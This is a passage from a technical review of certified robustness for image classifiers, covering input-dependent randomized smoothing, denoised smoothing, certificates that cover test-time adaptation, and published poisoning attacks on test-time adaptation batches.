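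Auto-Noise breaks the guarantee, because it chooses $\sigma$ by looking at the image it is about to certify. An attacker who changes the image can change the choice. As an example, take a classifier of single numbers that returns B for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and A for all others, and suppose that $\sigma$ can be 0.25 or 1. Ignoring the deduction for a finite number of votes, smoothing gives the following results:

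| Input | With $\sigma = 0.25$ | With $\sigma = 1$ | Choice with the larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B, radius 0.20 | A, radius 0.34 | A |
| 0.1 | B, radius 0.38 | A, radius 0.30 | B |

The input 0.3 receives class A with a radius of 0.34, but a perturbation of only −0.2 changes the prediction to B. Every radius in the table is correct for its own noise level, but no certificate covers the switch between the two levels. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states the general requirement that smoothing must use the same noise distribution for the original and the perturbed image.

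Auto-Noise draws new copies for the final certification, so the statistics of the vote count are valid. But the radii it produces are not proven for the procedure as a whole, and the headline ACRs of 1.102 and 1.148 depend on them. The ACRs for a single noise level are sound. On CIFAR-10 that ACR is 0.721, well above plain noise training and about equal to SmoothAdv. On ImageNet it is 0.711, below the 0.811 that the noise-trained network reaches without any adaptation.

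Another problem is that the returned label may not be the certified one. To preserve the original network's accuracy and its resistance to known attacks, Nandy and colleagues return that network's prediction and use the adapted copy only for the certificate. But the certificate guarantees only that the smoothed, adapted classifier keeps its own prediction. In the example, the radius of 0.34 belongs to class A, while the unsmoothed classifier assigns the input 0.3 to class B and changes its prediction as soon as the input passes 0.5.

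The two classifiers often differ in practice too. A CIFAR-10 network trained with perturbations up to size 1 classifies 81.6% of clean images correctly, but only 66.1% after adaptation and smoothing at $\sigma = 0.5$. On at least 15.5% of the images, the original network is right and the smoothed one gives another answer or abstains. Even where they agree, the certificate does not rule out that an attack within the radius changes the original network's prediction.

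Returning the smoothed classifier's label would restore the guarantee but lower the accuracy. Alternatively, the system could return a label only when both classifiers agree, and abstain otherwise. An attack within the certified radius could then force an abstention but could not produce a different label, apart from the small chance of error in the vote count. However, the system would refuse more images.

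### Remembering earlier certificates

The problem with Auto-Noise had already come up in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020), which adjusts $\sigma$ for each image by gradient ascent on the certified radius. The paper acknowledges that the ordinary certificate does not apply to the result, since another image inside the certified region may get a different $\sigma$ and a different prediction.

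The repair is to store every past input with its prediction and certified region. When a new image falls inside a stored region but would receive a different label, the system gives it the stored label and shrinks its certified region to fit inside the stored one. If the new image lies outside the stored region but the two regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer do. Regions with different labels therefore never overlap.

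This makes the predictions consistent, but they depend on the order in which images arrive. In the example above, if 0.3 comes first, the memory stores class A for everything from −0.04 to 0.64, and 0.1 later receives A. If 0.1 comes first, the memory stores B from −0.28 to 0.48, and 0.3 receives B. An attacker who submits a perturbed image before the clean one arrives can thus set the clean image's label. The memory also grows with every image, and several copies of the system would have to share it.

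Alfarra and colleagues report that adjusting $\sigma$ raised the best baseline's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet, without retraining. In their experiments, no two images with different labels had overlapping regions, so the memory never changed a result. This is reassuring for ordinary images, which tend to lie far apart, but an attacker would deliberately submit images that lie close together.

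### How much the noise may vary

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) examines whether a certificate could allow for a changing $\sigma$ without a memory. The paper repeats the worst-case argument behind the smoothing theorem with noise $\sigma_0$ at the original image and $\sigma_1$ at the perturbed one. The boundary of the worst-case classifier is then a sphere instead of a flat surface. The calculation still gives a valid radius, but only if $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are almost equal.

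The reason is that noise in many dimensions has a nearly constant length. For an image with $N$ colour values, the length is about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of 27.7, give or take 0.35. For $\sigma = 0.45$ it is 24.9, give or take 0.32. The two ranges hardly overlap. A base classifier could return A at one distance from the image and B at the other, so its majority could change even if the attacker left the image alone. Real networks probably don't behave like this, but a proof based only on the vote share cannot rule it out.

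For $\sigma_1 < \sigma_0$, the limit has a simple approximate form. If the leading class has probability $p$ at the original image, certification is impossible when

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} < \sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{N}}}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, the more exact calculation requires a ratio of at least 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. Even when all 100,000 votes agree, the CIFAR-10 minimum is 0.945. The two closest levels in Auto-Noise, 0.67 and 0.75, have a ratio of 0.89, so this theory cannot certify a CIFAR-10 image if an attacker might move it from one level to another. Nandy and colleagues still reported the Auto-Noise radii as certificates when they last revised their paper in July 2022, nine months after this analysis first appeared.

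Súkeník and colleagues also built a version that is sound. It sets

$$\sigma(x) = \sigma_b\,e^{\,r(\bar d(x)-m)},$$

where $\bar d(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to its 20 nearest training images, $\sigma_b$ is a base noise level and $m$ is a constant. A perturbation of size $a$ changes each of these distances by at most $a$, so it changes the logarithm of $\sigma$ by at most $ra$. The certificate then allows for the largest and smallest $\sigma$ that the attacker could cause at each distance.

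With $r = 0.01$, a perturbation of size 1 changes $\sigma$ by only about 1%, so the benefit is small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Súkeník and colleagues improved on constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by certifying some images beyond the usual maximum radius, but generally did worse at 0.5. They could not certify ImageNet images because the calculation became numerically unstable.

### Certifying the choice of noise

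A larger choice of noise levels is possible if the system can prove that an attacker cannot change the level. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, do this with two smoothed classifiers. The first looks at the image under a fixed amount of noise and chooses $\sigma$ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Because it is itself a smoothed classifier, its choice comes with a certified radius $R_\sigma$. The second classifies the image with the chosen noise and has a radius $R_c$. The final radius is

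$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

Every perturbed image within $R_\sigma$ gets the same $\sigma$, so the ordinary theorem applies there up to $R_c$. The limit that Súkeník and colleagues found does not matter here, because $\sigma$ is constant inside the certified region. Each of the two vote counts may fail with probability 0.05%, which keeps the total failure probability within the usual 0.1%.

The method took 22.58 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image using 10,000 noisy copies, compared with 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. After fine-tuning, it certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for Multiscale, an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn.

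The gain over a single well-chosen $\sigma$ is less clear. With the same classifier and no fine-tuning, the dual method certified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 3.5% at radius 2. At those radii, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified 49.5% and 0%, and a fixed $\sigma$ of 1 certified 32.2% and 4.9%. Choosing the noise for each image gave results between those of the two fixed levels at both radii. Mistakes in the choice reduce accuracy somewhat, and the certified radius of the choice limits the final radius.

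The theorem also allows a different base classifier for each noise level, and Sun, Mao and Vechev use this to send images to separately trained networks. The same arrangement could make Auto-Noise's certificates sound if an operator adapted and froze one network for each $\sigma$, then trained a smoothed selector to choose among them. The resulting ACR would probably be lower than 1.102, since the selector would make mistakes and no certificate could exceed the selector's own radius.

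How much a selector helps may depend on whether an adversary attacks it. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tests a network that sets the noise for each image, with and without attacks on that network. Its results suggest that choosing the noise per image is an advantage when the network is not attacked. However, an adversary who knows how the system works has no reason to avoid attacking the network.

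### Variable noise for text

For text, input length can serve as a simpler selector. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths a text classifier by randomly deleting tokens (words or word fragments) instead of adding Gaussian noise. Its certificate covers a number of single-token deletions, insertions or substitutions. Long texts usually remain recognisable after more deletions than short ones, so a fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others.

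An initial bound allows the deletion rate to depend on the text in any way, but certifying with it requires searching every text within the permitted number of edits. The main method therefore lets the rate depend only on the text's length. For example, five edits can change the length by at most five tokens, so an attacker can reach only a few deletion rates, and certification can use the worst case among them.

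Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This count grows extremely fast with each edit, so the improvement is less dramatic than it sounds. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, about five more substitutions would produce an increase that large.

Images in a benchmark usually all have the same size, so a rule cannot use length to set $\sigma$. It might use average brightness instead, because small perturbations barely change it. A perturbation of L2 size 0.5 changes the average value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.009. A rule that set $\sigma$ by broad bands of brightness would therefore keep the same noise throughout the certified region of most images. But brightness is probably a weak predictor of how much noise an image tolerates.

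### Removing the noise before classification

BN adaptation adjusts the network to noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead runs each noisy copy through a denoiser before classifying it with an ordinary network. The denoiser and network together form the base classifier. Since neither changes during certification, the smoothing theorem applies without further conditions.

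In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and at each step it estimates the noise in its input. For smoothing, a single step is enough. A noisy copy has the form $x+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The model estimates the noise as $\hat\varepsilon$ and subtracts it, which leaves

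$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon).$$

The following table compares the three approaches at a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5, where all the certificates are sound. It shows the percentage of test images that each approach classifies correctly and certifies to at least the given radius. Nandy and colleagues measured the first two approaches, and Sun, Mao and Vechev measured the third.

| Dataset and approach | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
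|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 62.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and BN adaptation | 53.8 | 45.6 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoiser | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| ImageNet, noise training | 68.2 | 54.4 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training and BN adaptation | 50.2 | 43.0 | 36.4 |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoiser | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 |

The denoiser does best everywhere except at radius 1 on CIFAR-10, where the adapted network is ahead by nearly nine points. The comparison favours the denoiser in that its classifiers are much larger. On ImageNet it combines a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, while the other two approaches use a ResNet-50. The diffusion model also has to process every noisy copy, whereas BN adaptation adds almost nothing to the computation needed for a certificate.

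Denoising introduces its own distribution shift. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ is never exact. By the formula above, the classifier receives the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the estimation error, a kind of image it was not trained on. They added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, denoised them in one step and compared the results with the originals. The difference grew with $\sigma$, both in L2 distance and on a measure of how similar images look to people.

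The certificate remains valid under this shift, but the predicted class can lose votes, which reduces the radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues address the shift by training the classifier on badly denoised images. For each training image, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it so that the denoised result misleads the classifier more, then train the classifier to label that result correctly. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

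Like noise training, training the classifier on denoised images requires labelled images and work before deployment. It prepares the classifier for the errors the denoiser makes on the training images, but a diffusion model that has learned mostly from clear photographs may make different errors in fog. An operator would have to test this on foggy images.

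## Certifying the adaptation step together with the prediction

Freezing the adapted network makes its certificates valid but prevents it from adapting to each test image. Two constructions allow this adaptation while keeping the certificates valid. One adapts the network to each noisy copy of the image separately and resets it afterwards. The other, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, divides the smoothing noise between two views of the image, using one to decide how to adapt and the other to inform the prediction.

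### Adapting to one noisy copy at a time

Let $\theta_0$ be the network's original parameters and $A$ an adaptation procedure that needs only one image. For every noisy copy $z$, the system does the following:

1. Load $\theta_0$.
2. Adapt to $z$ alone, which gives the parameters $A(\theta_0,z)$.
3. Classify $z$ with the adapted network and count the vote.
4. Discard the adapted parameters.

Together, these steps define a new base classifier,

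$$h(z) = f_{A(\theta_0,z)}(z).$$

$h$ is a fixed function, even though the parameters change during each call. It gives the same answer for the same $z$ whether $z$ came from $x$ or from $x+\delta$, and no copy influences another's vote. The ordinary theorem and its radius formula therefore apply to $h$. If $A$ involves random choices, such as random crops, the system must make these choices afresh for each copy.

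The two-number classifier from the discussion of attacked adaptation images shows the effect. It returns 1 if $a$ exceeds a threshold, which adaptation sets to $b$. For the image $a=1$, $b=0$, a certificate computed with the threshold held at 0 had a radius of 1, yet an attack of size 0.85 changed the prediction. With per-copy resetting, $h$ returns 1 whenever the noisy $a$ exceeds the noisy $b$. At $\sigma=1$ this happens with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or 0.76. Ignoring the deduction for a finite number of votes, the radius is therefore 0.71, and the attack of size 0.85 falls outside it. This radius equals the distance from the image to the line $a=b$, where the prediction changes.

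Certifying the adaptation step together with the prediction requires one adaptation for each of up to 100,000 noisy copies of an image. Niu and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds per image for MEMO, which adapts to single images. At that speed, a standard certificate with 100,000 copies would take 31 hours, and certifying 500 images would take almost two years on one graphics card. Using fewer copies saves time but lowers the largest possible certified radius. With 1,000 copies and $\sigma=0.25$, a certificate would take about 19 minutes, and the radius could not exceed 0.62, compared with 0.95 for 100,000 copies.

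### Which adaptation methods fit

BN adaptation and TENT do not fit this form when they compute their statistics from a batch, because the prediction for $z$ then depends on the other images or copies in the batch. Statistics computed from $z$ alone are usually too poor to replace the stored ones.

Blending the stored statistics with those of the single copy is a workable compromise. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, it gave a little over a third of the improvement from a large adaptation set. It needs no gradient step, so each vote takes little more computation than usual. The software must compute the statistics separately for every copy, even when it processes many together.

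Minimising the entropy of a single prediction raises the probability of the leading class, which by itself does not change the vote. An update to shared parameters could change some votes, but the loss does not favour the correct class when another class leads.

*MEMO* (2021) avoids this by minimising the entropy of the average prediction over altered versions of the image. It takes one gradient step on all the network's parameters and then classifies the original image, so it fits the per-copy form directly. Suppose a network gives "ship" a probability of 0.55 and "truck" 0.45 on a noisy copy, but the averages over the altered versions are 0.3 and 0.7. The update then pushes the network towards "truck", and the vote may change. But Niu and colleagues measured MEMO's benefit on corrupted images without added smoothing noise, so it is unknown whether it would win more votes on noisy copies.

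### Smoothing as a form of privacy

Per-copy resetting uses the same noisy copy for adaptation and classification. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, by Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), instead makes two noisy observations of the original image and uses the result of the first to choose what to observe in the second. Its proof uses differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much a computation's output can reveal about one person's record in a dataset. The computation includes enough random noise that changing one record barely changes the distribution of outputs. Smoothing applies the same idea to an image instead of a dataset, with a small perturbation of the image in place of the change to one record. If the output distributions for the original and perturbed images are nearly the same, no class can be much more probable for one image than for the other.

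Suppose two images are a distance $r$ apart and Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ is added to one of them. Telling which image the noisy copy came from is as hard as telling from one draw whether a normal variable with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean $\mu = r/\sigma$. So a class with probability $p$ on the original image has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\mu)$ on the perturbed one. The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses the same bound and gives the same radius.

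The privacy formulation is useful because of two further rules. Any processing of a noisy output is free, provided that it does not go back to the image. This rule also covers per-copy resetting, since adaptation and classification both use only the noisy copy. And when a computation takes several noisy looks at the image, their values of $\mu$ combine as

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}.$$

Substituting $r/\sigma_1$ and $r/\sigma_2$ shows that two looks give the same protection as one look with noise $\sigma$, where

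$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

For example, two looks with a noise level of 0.707 give $2+2=4$, the same total as one look at 0.5. If the first look uses more noise, say $\sigma_1=1$, the second can use less, $\sigma_2=0.577$.

For two separate looks at the same image, the rule holds because averaging two copies with noise of 0.707 produces one copy with noise of 0.5. It also holds when the second look depends on the result of the first. The logarithm of the density ratio measures the evidence that an output came from the perturbed image. After the first look, this evidence has a variance of $\mu_1^2$. The second look adds at most $\mu_2^2$, whatever the first one returned, because its noise always hides a change of size $r$ to the required degree. The total variance is therefore at most $\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2$, and adaptation adds nothing to this bound beyond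 the contributions of the two looks.

The rule also shows what was missing from Auto-Noise, which tries out noise levels on the image before certifying it but does not account for this search in the certificate. The search uses 1,000 noisy copies at $\sigma=0.12$, plus copies at other noise levels. Those 1,000 copies alone are equivalent to a single copy with noise of about 0.004, so accounting for them would leave almost no certified radius.

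### Looking once to choose a mask, and again to classify

The image classifier in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* produces each vote as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level $\sigma_1$ to the image.
2. Run this noisy image through a small network, which returns a mask $w$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
3. Multiply the original image by the mask and add new noise.
4. Combine the two noisy images pixel by pixel, giving more weight to whichever is less noisy there.
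5. Classify the combined image.

Every vote repeats all five steps, including the choice of mask, so that the votes stay independent. The mask network and the classifier are trained together on labelled images and stay fixed during certification, so the choice of mask is the only adaptation.

The mask is intended for perturbations measured by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. An attacker limited to a change of $r$ per value can change all $d$ values at once, moving the image an L2 distance of $r\sqrt d$. Ordinary smoothing therefore has to divide its L2 radius by $\sqrt d$ to get an L∞ radius. An L2 radius of 0.5 protects each colour value against a change of about 2.3 grey levels out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image, but only a third of a grey level on a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph.

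Masking reduces the number of values through which the attacker can act. After multiplication by $w$, a change of $r$ per value moves the image by at most $r\|w\|_2$ instead of $r\sqrt d$, so the second look needs noise of only

$$\sigma_2\,\frac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt d}.$$

Suppose the relevant object fills one ninth of the image, and the mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. An overall noise level of 0.5 is split evenly between two looks, which gives each a noise level of 0.707 before masking. Masking out the background lowers the second look's noise to 0.236. Combining the two looks lowers the noise on the object to 0.224, less than half the 0.5 that ordinary smoothing would add. The background, which isn't needed for classification, keeps the first look's noise of 0.707.

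The mask does not give the same reduction against an L2 attacker, who can put the whole perturbation into the unmasked pixels and so can still move the masked image by the full distance. The composition rule remains valid in L2, but using it this way does not enlarge the L2 radii reported elsewhere in research on certified corruption robustness.

### How much masking helped

Lyu and colleagues tested classifiers on images that were mostly irrelevant background. They placed 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of background photographs up to 96 pixels wide, so the classifier had to find the relevant part. They certified 200 test images with 50,000 noisy samples each and repeated the training with three random seeds. The table gives the percentage classified correctly at radius 0 with an overall noise of $\sigma=1$.

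| Image width | Ordinary smoothing | Mask fixed in training | Noise distribution learned in training | Noise set by distance to training images | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.0 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| 48 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 44.3 | 34.1 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.5 | 50.4 |
| 96 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 10.4 | 56.3 |

The lead over the best alternative grows from 1.3 points without a background to 15 points with the largest one. Súkeník and colleagues' method, which sets noise by distance to the training images, falls to the level of guessing. A mask fixed in training also helps little, because the object appears in a different place each time.

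The adaptive method does better on the widest images than on the plain ones. The noise level is the same in every row, but the L∞ radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, so the same majority certifies a radius only a third as large on a 96-pixel image as on a 32-pixel one. The mask uses this weaker requirement to reduce the noise on the object, while ordinary smoothing adds the same noise everywhere.

On plain CIFAR-10 images, the benefit is small. Over the full test set of 10,000 images, the adaptive mask improved on well-tuned ordinary smoothing by 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the noise level. Tuning the training settings of ordinary smoothing had already added 1.8 to 3.5 points.

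A more natural test used CelebA, a set of face photographs, where the task was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open. Random crops to 160 by 160 pixels varied the mouth's position. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0% at $\sigma=0.25$ and from 83.3% to 91.0% at $\sigma=1$. Certified accuracy rose much more, for example from 45.0% to 79.3% at $\sigma=0.5$ and an L∞ radius of 0.004, just over one grey level. The adaptive masks concentrated on the area around the mouth, whereas the fixed mask stayed almost uniform.

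Both tasks suit the method because a small part of the image contains everything the classifier needs. On unmodified ImageNet images, training the whole system raised accuracy at radius 0 by 0.2 points at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.9 at $\sigma=1$, but lowered it by 0.8 at $\sigma=0.25$. The largest reported gain in certified accuracy was 1.6 points, from 48.9% to 50.5%, at a radius of 0.001. That radius is a quarter of the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, so the gain of 1.4 points at a radius of 0.005, from 21.7% to 23.1%, is more meaningful in practice.

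The usual certification procedure does not count part of the improvement. It abstains unless one class has more than half the votes, which is difficult with a thousand classes. When Lyu and colleagues counted how often the class with the most votes was correct, the adaptive mask raised accuracy at $\sigma=1$ from 47.9% to 53.8%. Many of the additional correct predictions had less than half the votes. Bounding the runner-up class separately might allow some of them to be certified.

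The extra network roughly doubles certification time. One 32-by-32-pixel image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing on the same graphics card. A gradient step for every copy would take far longer.

### Guiding a diffusion model with many noisy looks

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to L2 perturbations and to more than two looks at the input in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. Ordinary denoised smoothing adds all the noise to the image at once and then removes it. Their method starts from pure noise and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a picture step by step, steering it towards the input.

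At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image $\hat x$. The method moves this prediction towards the actual input $x$,

$$\hat x \leftarrow (1-s)\,\hat x + s\,x,$$

with $s$ set to 0.8 or 0.9. It then mixes the result into the current noisy image and adds fresh noise. Because of the fresh noise, each step amounts to a noisy look at $x$. If the step gives $\hat x$ a weight of $c_t$ and adds noise of level $\sigma_t$, the look contributes $(s\,c_t/\sigma_t)^2$ to a running total that must not exceed $1/\sigma^2$. Once the total reaches this limit, the guidance stops. The remaining denoising steps no longer use the input and are therefore free.

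The diffusion model sets $\sigma_t$ for each pixel according to the current state of the image, so the privacy loss of later steps is not known in advance. The original composition rule requires noise levels fixed beforehand. Shpilevskiy and colleagues instead use a privacy filter, a theorem from differential privacy that allows the privacy loss of later steps to depend on earlier outputs as long as the total stays below a preset limit. The certificate then has the usual L2 radius for noise of level $\sigma$.

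The test used 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class. The following table gives the percentage certified with the correct class at radius 0. DensePure is an earlier method that adds the noise once and denoises in many steps without using the input again. In the five-vote versions, each vote of the smoothed classifier is a majority vote over five denoised images.

| Method | $\sigma=1.0$ | $\sigma=1.5$ | $\sigma=2.0$ |
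|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Guided steps, then one-step denoising | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided steps, then further denoising, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

One-step denoising does best at the lowest noise level, where it already produces clear images. At the higher levels, guidance beats it by four to six points, even without the additional votes. But DensePure with five votes improves on one-step denoising by about as much. The guided five-vote version beats DensePure by only 1.2 and 0.8 points, or three and two images out of 250. The experiment shows that a many-step adaptive certificate works on large images, but gives little evidence that the improvement comes from adapting to the input.

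Guidance can also fail by adding detail that doesn't belong to the original, because each step mixes the input with the model's prediction. Shpilevskiy and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog that becomes a sharp cat.

Sun, Mao and Vechev criticise *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* for splitting a fixed noise budget, which limits how far it can adapt to each image, and for not extending to L2. The L2 criticism applies more to the mask than to the composition rule, since guided diffusion uses a version of that rule for an L2 certificate. Sun, Mao and Vechev's own method, which certifies the choice of noise level, is the more direct option for an operator who wants to vary the noise by image.

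### Adapting to a stream

Per-copy resetting, adaptive masks and guided denoising adapt to each input separately, so they carry nothing over from one foggy image to the next, even though fog affects thousands of images in the same way. A mask network trained on clear photographs may also choose poor masks in fog. An operator could freeze a model that has already adapted to 500 foggy images and use it as the starting point for per-copy adaptation. The certificate would hold because the starting parameters stay constant, but the model would learn nothing more from the stream until the operator updated those parameters.

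No published certificate appears to cover online updates of the kind that TENT makes. The closest result for streams comes from Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*. They consider models whose predictions depend only on the last $w$ inputs, each with Gaussian noise added once. If the attacker's perturbations have an average L2 size of $\epsilon$, the model's average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by at most

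$$w\cdot\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the Gauss error function. The bound does not grow with the length of the stream, and the model needs only one noisy copy of each input. But it guarantees nothing about any individual prediction.

BN statistics recomputed from the last $w$ images would satisfy the window condition, but the bound grows in proportion to $w$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a window of 200 images, it guarantees a loss below ten percentage points only if the average perturbation is smaller than about 0.0006. TENT has no window, because its parameters depend on every earlier image. Kumar and colleagues note that existing guarantees for such models weaken as the stream gets longer until they guarantee nothing.

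In *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) certify that an update lowers the expected error rate below that of the original model. Their bound does not cover perturbations of individual images. When they applied it to TENT on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, it rejected every update because one of its error terms alone averaged 45.9 percentage points. They describe finding a useful certificate for unrestricted adaptation of neural networks as an open problem.

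Certificates that cover a learning step and a prediction together exist for ordinary training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the privacy guarantee of noisy training with that of a noisy test input, and tests the result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It replaces the simple composition rule for Gaussian noise with a numerical one that handles different kinds of randomness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) treats training and inference as one function and smooths it by randomly sampling the data and adding noise to images and labels. Both start from a labelled training set, whereas online adaptation has an unlabelled stream that keeps growing.

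A private version of TENT now supplies one of the missing parts. In 2024, *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* suggested that noisy gradient updates might help to certify test-time optimisation. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier paper, applied such updates to TENT, EATA, SAR and two newer methods to protect the privacy of test images. The method computes a separate gradient for each image in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to that length, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau C$. Replacing one image can move the sum by at most $2C$, which gives $\mu = 2/\tau$. Each image enters only one update, and later updates depend on it only through that update's noisy result, so the guarantee for a single image does not weaken over time.

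This works only if each image affects only its own gradient. Batch normalisation breaks this condition, so Li, Tang and colleagues used a vision transformer with layer normalisation. They report a small loss of accuracy on ImageNet-C at an adequate level of privacy. Limiting the gradients without adding noise raised accuracy by between 0.1% and 4.1%, depending on the method.

Their guarantee concerns privacy, but the composition rule suggests how to turn it into a robustness certificate. The operator would run many copies of the network on the same stream, each with its own noise in the updates and in the current image, and take a majority vote. If an attacker may replace one earlier image and perturb the current one by $r$, the rule gives

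$$\mu = \sqrt{\left(\frac{2}{\tau}\right)^2+\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)^2}.$$

With $\tau=4$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, $\mu$ is 0.71, so the leading class needs a probability above 0.76. If the attacker replaces one image in each of $k$ batches, the first term under the root is multiplied by $k$. The required probability rises to about 0.95 for 10 batches and exceeds 0.9999997 for 100, which is too high to establish with any realistic number of votes.

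## Tampered adaptation data and failures that go unnoticed

The certificate of a frozen adapted model covers changes to the test image but not to the adaptation set. An attacker who supplies some of the adaptation images can change the network before certification begins, and the certificates will then be valid for the tampered network.

Take the classifier that returns 1 if its input exceeds $\mu$, the mean of the adaptation set. Suppose 475 genuine images have a mean of 0 and an attacker adds 25 images with a value of 20, which moves the overall mean to 1. An untouched test image at 0.5 should receive class 1 with a certified radius of 0.5. It now receives class 0 with the same radius, so the tampering can't be detected from the certificate.

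The danger of tampering depends on who can contribute images. Anyone can upload images to a public web service, and the uploader controls every pixel. An attacker can tamper with a roadside camera's adaptation set only by putting objects in front of the lens or breaking into the system that stores the images.

### Attacks on adaptation batches

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, described what they believed to be the first attack that works by adding malicious images to a test batch. The attacker knows the network's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch, but has no access to the training data. The attacker adds a few images to try to make the network give one chosen image a particular wrong label, or to raise the error rate on the rest of the batch. When 5% of the images were malicious, the attack on a single chosen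 image succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C.

Wu and colleagues did not test methods that adapt to one image at a time, because those methods' predictions don't depend on other users' images. Per-copy resetting gives the same protection, as long as nobody has tampered with the starting parameters.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who prepares malicious images on a substitute network. The attack greatly degraded all four adaptation methods tested, including TENT. Performance always recovered later, but the researchers considered the temporary drop large enough to cause a safety incident. A model frozen after such an attack would not recover this way, because it no longer learns from the ordinary images that follow.

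Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that these threat models assume too much. An attacker on a cloud service cannot normally read the changing parameters or other users' images, and cannot submit all the malicious images before adaptation starts. In their own threat model, the attacker knows only the original weights, which are often public, and trains a substitute network on the service's replies to images the attacker submits.

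They measured the error on other users' images in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The table includes a version of Wu and colleagues' attack adapted to the stricter rules and two new attacks. One uses images that make the network uncertain, and the other uses images that the network classifies confidently but wrongly.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Uncertain images | Confident errors |
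|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The strongest attacks raised the error of TENT and EATA above the 43.8% measured without adaptation. The attacks added less than three points to the error of CoTTA, which learns from a slowly averaged copy of its own network, and ROID, which keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested, which is fair for CoTTA and ROID but not for TENT.

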